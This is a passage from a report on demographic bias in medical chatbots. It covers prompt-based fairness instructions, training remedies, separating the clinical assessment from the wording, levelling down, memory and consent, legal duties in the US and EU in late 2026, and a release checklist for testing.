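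Saravi and colleagues put sex and race in labelled fields. They warn that including the same details in the patient's story instead could weaken, strengthen or reverse the effects they found.

A hospital that deletes race from all its records can't check whether its chatbot under-triages Black patients, because it no longer knows which patients are Black. It is safer to store race data separately from the model's input and use it only for testing.

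### Telling the model to be fair

Adding a sentence to the prompt is easy, and guidance on clinical AI increasingly recommends including one about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Mardian and Liu (2026) found in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* that such sentences can make a model introduce patient characteristics that nobody mentioned.

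Researchers gave 47 models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions in four versions. One version was the question alone. The others each added one sentence, which was irrelevant, medical but unrelated to equity (such as advice to avoid common diagnostic errors), or about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Another model read all 376,000 answers and recorded whether each one introduced a characteristic, such as race or income, that the question hadn't stated. The DEI sentence raised the share of such answers from 0.7% to 33.1%, and the share rose in all 47 models. With the irrelevant sentence, it stayed at 0.7%.

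One question described a 40-year-old woman with a painless, growing swelling in her neck and signs of an overactive thyroid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly chose silent thyroiditis, a temporary inflammation, in the three versions without DEI instructions. When the prompt included an instruction to account for disparities affecting minorities, the model weighed rates in "Black and Hispanic women" and switched to a different disease, Hashimoto's thyroiditis, even though the question had not given the patient's race.

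Most of the additions were less harmful. About 91% were general statements about a population and didn't describe the patient. An instruction to consider disparities is partly a request to mention them, so many of these answers were following the prompt. The table shows how often the answers went beyond mentioning disparities. A second, stricter model confirmed the figures in the last four rows.

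| What happened in the answer | Share of answers with the DEI sentence |
|---|---|
| It mentioned a characteristic that the question hadn't stated | 33.1% |
| The added characteristic changed the chosen option | 2.4% |
| The reasoning relied on a stereotype | 0.90% |
| It attributed the characteristic to this patient | 0.71% |
| It attributed the characteristic to this patient and changed the option | 0.25% |

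The 2.4% is hard to reconcile with the fall in overall accuracy. Mardian and Liu report that 99.8% of these changes were towards a wrong option, which would be about 2,250 of the 94,000 answers. But overall accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 72.0%, or by about 750 answers. Either the DEI sentence also corrected some 1,500 other answers, or many of the answers that the judging model attributed to demographics would have been wrong anyway. The paper gives no noise floor that could help distinguish these explanations.

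Between 14% and 56% of answers introduced a characteristic, depending on how the instruction was worded. Long instructions about social conditions were the most likely to make a model assume something about the individual patient. Leading commercial models did it more often (49%) than models trained for medicine (19%), perhaps because they follow instructions more closely. Mardian and Liu suspect, but didn't test, that other instructions have similar effects. For example, "consider cost-effectiveness" might lead a model to bring up a patient's insurance.

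They also didn't measure whether the DEI sentence made answers fairer to anyone, so a developer can't weigh its benefits against these errors. Other evidence on prompting is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that telling models to be unbiased often made them worse at noticing differences that matter. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports that the number of significant race and sex differences varied with prompt style, although accuracy didn't change significantly. Asking the models to reason step by step may have reduced the differences.

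Narrow instructions, such as "Use only facts stated in the record" and "give every patient the same warning signs", seem safer than a general appeal to fairness because they tell the model what to do without bringing up race. Xu and colleagues tested an instruction of this kind, to keep medical content fixed, and it helped most of their models a little. A developer still has to run the same tests with and without any such instruction.

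### Further training

Training changes the model itself, so its effect doesn't depend on a sentence in the prompt. A developer can write pairs of cases that differ only in an irrelevant characteristic and train the model to give the correct answer to both. The training has to reward correctness as well as consistency, because matching answers can both be wrong. It also needs pairs in which the answer should differ, such as a pregnant and a non-pregnant patient who ask about the same drug. Without such pairs, the model may learn to ignore pregnancy.

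Some evidence suggests that specialised training helps. In *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, researchers trained models to spot mentions of needs such as housing. When the researchers inserted descriptions such as "Hispanic" into sentences about patients' lives, the trained models changed their output less often than ChatGPT did. But this task is much simpler than giving medical advice.

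Training on names and labels may not carry over to dialect or spelling, which is one explanation for the effects of writing style that Kearney and colleagues found. Most hospitals also can't retrain a commercial model, so they depend on its developer, whose next update may undo any improvement.

Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity while it runs. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) reports that this could change the patient's gender in model-invented cases while leaving other attributes alone. The method could become a precise tool, but changing an invented patient's gender falls far short of making the model's advice equally good for men and women.

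### Deciding first and choosing the words afterwards

The remaining remedy is to separate the medical assessment from the writing. A model first reads the medical facts and lists the possible causes, urgency, tests, warning signs and follow-up. A model then uses that list and the patient's preferred style to write the reply. A final check extracts the same items from the reply and compares them with the list. If the list contains "emergency department today" and the reply suggests an appointment this week, the software rejects the reply.

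This division would stop the choice of tone from affecting the urgency. The woman could get sympathy and short words, but the second step could not replace angina with stress. The division also makes errors easier to trace, because a tester can compare the lists for men and women without interpreting the prose.

This approach wouldn't remove bias in the first step, where the model still has to read something about the patient. Rewriting the patient's account in clinical language beforehand may help, but it can lose or invent facts. The first step also needs some details that look like style, such as sudden confusion or worry about the cost of a taxi to hospital. If the patient later mentions a new symptom, the system has to go back to the first step.

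The evidence for this design is indirect, so a developer should test it against a single-step version of the same model. But it allows the wording to vary without changing the advice, which none of the other remedies guarantees.

### Closing a gap by making someone worse off

Any of these remedies can close a gap by making answers worse for the group that had been getting better ones. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this levelling down and argues that many fairness measures lead to it. If a measure records only the difference between two groups, a developer can satisfy it by helping one group or by harming the other.

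Suppose that 100 men and 100 women who are having heart attacks ask a chatbot for advice. The developer has an original version and three possible corrections. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Version | Men sent to emergency care | Women sent to emergency care | Gap | Heart attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 80 | 15 | 25 |
| Correction A | 80 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Correction B | 96 | 90 | 6 | 14 |
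| Correction C | 95 | 95 | 0 | 10 |

Correction C is the best, but it may not be achievable. A developer who looked only at the gap would choose A over B, even though A misses 15 more of the men's heart attacks and finds no more of the women's. Correction B leaves a gap but finds ten more of the women's heart attacks and one more of the men's.

Mittelstadt and colleagues call the underlying habit "strict egalitarianism by default". Researchers in the field say they aim to improve outcomes for disadvantaged groups, but their measures often make equality the only goal. Mittelstadt and colleagues also find that researchers don't do the measurement and analysis needed to justify levelling down, and they propose a framework based on harms instead. For this chatbot, that could mean counting the missed heart attacks in each group and requiring the chatbot to send at least 90 of every 100 patients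 to hospital, whatever their sex. Corrections B and C meet that standard, but A doesn't.

In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, Derek Parfit considered the view that inequality is bad in itself. This view implies that blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one way, since it would remove an inequality between them and the blind. Many people find this absurd because nobody would gain.

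Larry Temkin, an egalitarian, accepts the conclusion but denies that it is absurd. In *Inequality* (1993), he argues that equality is one value among several, so levelling down can be better in one respect and much worse overall. An egalitarian can therefore reject correction A as firmly as anyone else. Temkin also questions the assumption that an outcome can be better in some respect only if it is better for somebody. Many of us think something is wrong when wicked people end up happier than good people, even if the alternative would benefit no one.

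Another egalitarian reply matters more in practice because some medical care is scarce. Suppose ten men and ten women are equally ill and a clinic can see ten patients today. A model that overrates men's urgency gives men eight of the places. Correcting the men's ratings might give each sex five places, so the clinic would see three fewer men and three more women. The women gain from this correction, which looks like levelling down only if we examine the men's results alone.

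Giving one patient information doesn't leave less for others. Leaving the danger signs out of a man's reply doesn't help any woman, so there is almost no justification for levelling down the information patients receive. Removing unnecessary care is different, because a high-income patient is better off without a pointless scan.

### Plain language for everyone

If a chatbot uses plain language with everyone, it doesn't have to guess who needs it. Health educators call this approach "universal precautions". The name comes from infection control, where staff handle all blood as if it could carry a virus because they can't tell by looking which blood does. Clinicians also can't reliably tell by looking which patients will struggle with medical text, and a patient who normally reads it easily may struggle when frightened or in pain. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality publishes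 a toolkit that helps clinics work this way.

In the earlier example, 30% of Black patients and 20% of white patients needed the plain reply, and choosing by race failed many people in both groups. If the chatbot instead sends the plain reply to 100 patients from each group, nobody gets a reply that is too technical. Of these 200 patients, 150 get simpler words than they need, but not because of their race, and any of them can ask for more detail.

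The chatbot can then let users choose by offering everyone the same options, such as a shorter answer, a technical one or an explanation of how the heart works. Ruth would ask for simple language as she did before, and Denise would get the same offer as Claire. The offer should come after the urgent instruction to go to hospital, because nobody with new chest tightness should have to choose a reading level first. The developer also shouldn't preselect an option by age or postcode, because the chatbot would then be guessing again what each user needs.

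Plain wording alone may not do enough to help patients understand. It made no difference to comprehension in the trial by Mac and colleagues, which kept the length and content the same. Clinics therefore often combine it with "teach-back", in which a patient explains the plan in her own words. A chatbot could ask, "What would make you call an ambulance?" If she doesn't mention tightness that continues at rest, it can explain that point again. Her answer is much better evidence of what she has understood than her race or vocabulary.

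### Consent and stored profiles

A chatbot can remember the style a user chose, so she does not have to ask for it again. But the same memory may also record her age, job and panic attacks, and she may not know that any of this is stored.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 7,051 memories that ChatGPT had saved about 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The chat histories came from the same collection that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used. Zaman and Hoque classed 95.4% of the memories as saved without the user asking, and 41.1% as containing health disclosures.

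The 41.1% figure is probably too high. The model that labelled the memories also gave each one a privacy score, and the lowest score meant no personal health data. Only 18.3% of all the memories scored higher, so more than half of those labelled as health disclosures had a score that contradicted the label. Most of the disclosures (62%) were details such as age, gender or occupation, which are less private than a diagnosis but can skew a later medical answer.

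The audit also measured whether users asked ChatGPT to save a memory, which is different from whether they consented to it. The researchers looked for words such as "remember" in the message just before each memory, so they could have missed requests made earlier or in other words. OpenAI did tell users on its help page that ChatGPT might save details without a request, but that it had been trained not to save sensitive information this way. Few people read that page, so it is weak evidence that a user agreed to a lasting record of her illness.

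Saving a fact can also change its meaning. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT recorded passing symptoms as lasting traits, as in a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough" (they altered the details of their examples for privacy). Similarly, a note that the 52-year-old "has panic attacks" could remain long after the attacks stopped.

By September 2026, OpenAI had replaced the list of memories with a summary that doesn't show individual entries by default, though users could switch back. The audit covers only the older system. Hiding individual entries makes it harder for users to notice and remove an outdated diagnosis.

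People may also tell a chatbot more once it remembers them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had summaries of earlier sessions for some participants, a profile based on a questionnaire for others, and no personal information for the rest.

Personalisation made no detectable difference to how close people felt to the chatbot, how many of its impossible suggestions they accepted or how much they regretted sharing information. But the number of personal details people disclosed rose faster with the chatbot that remembered (about 0.25 per session) than with the one without personal information (0.16). Over the whole study, people disclosed an average of 3.3 and 3.0 details per session respectively, a difference that just missed statistical significance after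 correction. People in the memory group didn't rate their conversations as more intimate, so they may not have noticed that they were sharing more.

The study concerned relationship advice, and health conversations may be different. The chatbots also had instructions to use only what people had stated, so the study can't show how people react when a system acts on guesses about them. If the increase in disclosure is real, though, asking for consent only on the first day isn't enough, because a user can't foresee what she will tell the chatbot days or years later.

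Zaman and Hoque recommend a short notice whenever the system saves a health fact, with a button to undo it. They also want users to be able to block the storage of health information while keeping preferences such as writing style. But blocking all health information can exclude facts that matter for safety, such as the bowel surgery that made ChatGPT's exercise advice dangerous for one user. A good design would let a patient keep the record of her surgery and delete the record of her panic attacks. It would also show her when an answer relies on a stored fact and prompt her to confirm whether the fact is still true. The system shouldn't save guesses about her race or education, because they have no comparable medical use.

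### Who is responsible

A doctor who edits and sends an AI-written reply is responsible for it. But she sees only the reply for her own patient, so she can't tell that the model would have written something more urgent for a man. A ten-point gap in emergency referrals becomes visible only when someone compares hundreds of answers. The organisations that can make that comparison therefore have to be responsible for the pattern.

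The model's developer controls its training and knows when it changes. The company that builds the medical product, which may also be the developer, decides which patient details and instructions go into the prompt. A hospital decides which tasks to give the system, and only the hospital can test the system on its own patients' messages. The hospital's contract with the supplier should therefore specify who tests for differences between groups, who must give notice of an update, and who can switch the system off. When the public uses a chatbot directly, no hospital or doctor is involved, so the company that runs it is responsible for nearly all of this.

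Patients shouldn't have to protect themselves by hiding who they are. A woman who pretends to be a man to get a more urgent answer about her chest symptoms may get a worse answer about her pelvic pain.

### What the law requires in late 2026

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under it that includes § 92.210, on "patient care decision support tools", which are automated or non-automated tools that support clinical decisions. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools* explains that hospitals, other providers and health insurers must make reasonable efforts to identify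 and mitigate discrimination when they use such tools, including AI. This duty has applied since May 2025.

Section 92.210 is still in force. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur* (2026) doesn't list § 92.210 among the affected parts, and it confirms that the rule's other provisions remain in force. HHS has said it will continue to enforce the protections for race, colour, national origin, age and disability, and those for sex that the court left in place. But it can't use the cancelled provisions to act against a hospital whose AI tool treats transgender patients worse.

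How HHS will enforce the rule is less certain than what the rule says. Even before the court's decision, the American College of Radiology noted that HHS had reorganised and had removed several online resources on compliance, which made its intentions harder to judge. In July 2026, HHS also ended "disparate-impact" liability, with immediate effect, in its regulations under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin (HHS, 2026). LeadingAge explains that those regulations had covered conduct with a discriminatory effect as well as intentional discrimination.

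The July rule changes the Title VI regulations, not § 92.210. But Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so the change could influence how HHS reads both. If a model simplifies its reply to Denise because her record states her race, it treats her differently by race. A model that simplifies replies to anyone who writes in a particular dialect may never use race, yet still affect mostly Black patients. HHS now seems less likely to pursue the second kind of case, although the harm to a patient could be the same.

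Hospitals may also get less information from suppliers. Yesil (2026), in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*, reports that another HHS rule, HTI-5, drops the requirement for certified health software to come with "model cards", which describe how a predictive AI tool works and how well it performs. Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, has promised to keep providing such documents, but smaller suppliers don't have to. Hospitals still have their duty under § 92.210, so they will have to require this information in their contracts or do more of the testing themselves.

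Section 1557 applies to organisations that receive federal health funding. A company that offers a chatbot directly to the public and receives no such funding is probably not covered, even if millions of people use the chatbot to decide whether to see a doctor.

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices and systems that triage emergency patients. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* amended the Act in July 2026 and describes one of these duties, which requires providers to have practices to detect, prevent and correct biases that could affect people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination.

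The same regulation, which entered into force on 27 July according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, postpones the high-risk duties. They will apply to stand-alone systems, including those for emergency triage, from 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which the National Law Review notes include medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Until then, medical-device, data-protection and equality law still apply. Even after those dates, a general chatbot may not count as high-risk if its maker doesn't intend it for medical use.

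The Act originally let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The European Union has now extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. Such use must be exceptional and strictly necessary, with safeguards. A European hospital can therefore have a legal basis for checking whether a chatbot serves ethnic minorities worse, without giving the chatbot anyone's ethnicity.

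### A release checklist

The law leaves most of the detail to the people who approve a system. Before testing, they should agree with clinicians on which characteristics are irrelevant to each case, which items every answer must contain, and how large a difference would matter. Because no model is free of errors, they should also set a maximum rate for rare errors.

A written medical reason should include the characteristic, the disease or treatment it affects, the evidence, and the exact change it justifies. It should also include a clinician's name, a review date, and the facts about an individual that would override it. For example, a reason for listing angina first for 52-year-old men should state that the urgency and the warning signs stay the same for women.

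| What the test finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| Urgency, tests or treatment shift with a characteristic or writing style that clinicians judged irrelevant | Block release |
| One group's answers more often lack an essential warning sign, threshold or next step | Block release |
| The model invents facts about patients and relies on them more often than the agreed maximum | Block release |
| Replies or notes contain pet names for older patients, unexplained doubt or blame for being poor | Block release |
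| A correction closes a gap by withholding information or care that a group needs | Block release |
| The test is too small to rule out a difference that would matter | Block release until a larger test rules it out |
| The order of diagnoses, the urgency or the treatment changes with age, sex, pregnancy or ancestry | Require a written medical reason |
| A calculation or prompt uses race | Require a written medical reason, with evidence that each group gets more accurate results and that no better measure is available |
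| Vocabulary, length or examples differ, but the medical items match and readers know what to do | Let it stand |
| The patient asked for a different style or more detail, and the essential items are still there | Let it stand |
| Average warmth differs slightly, and people from each group find both replies respectful | Let it stand |
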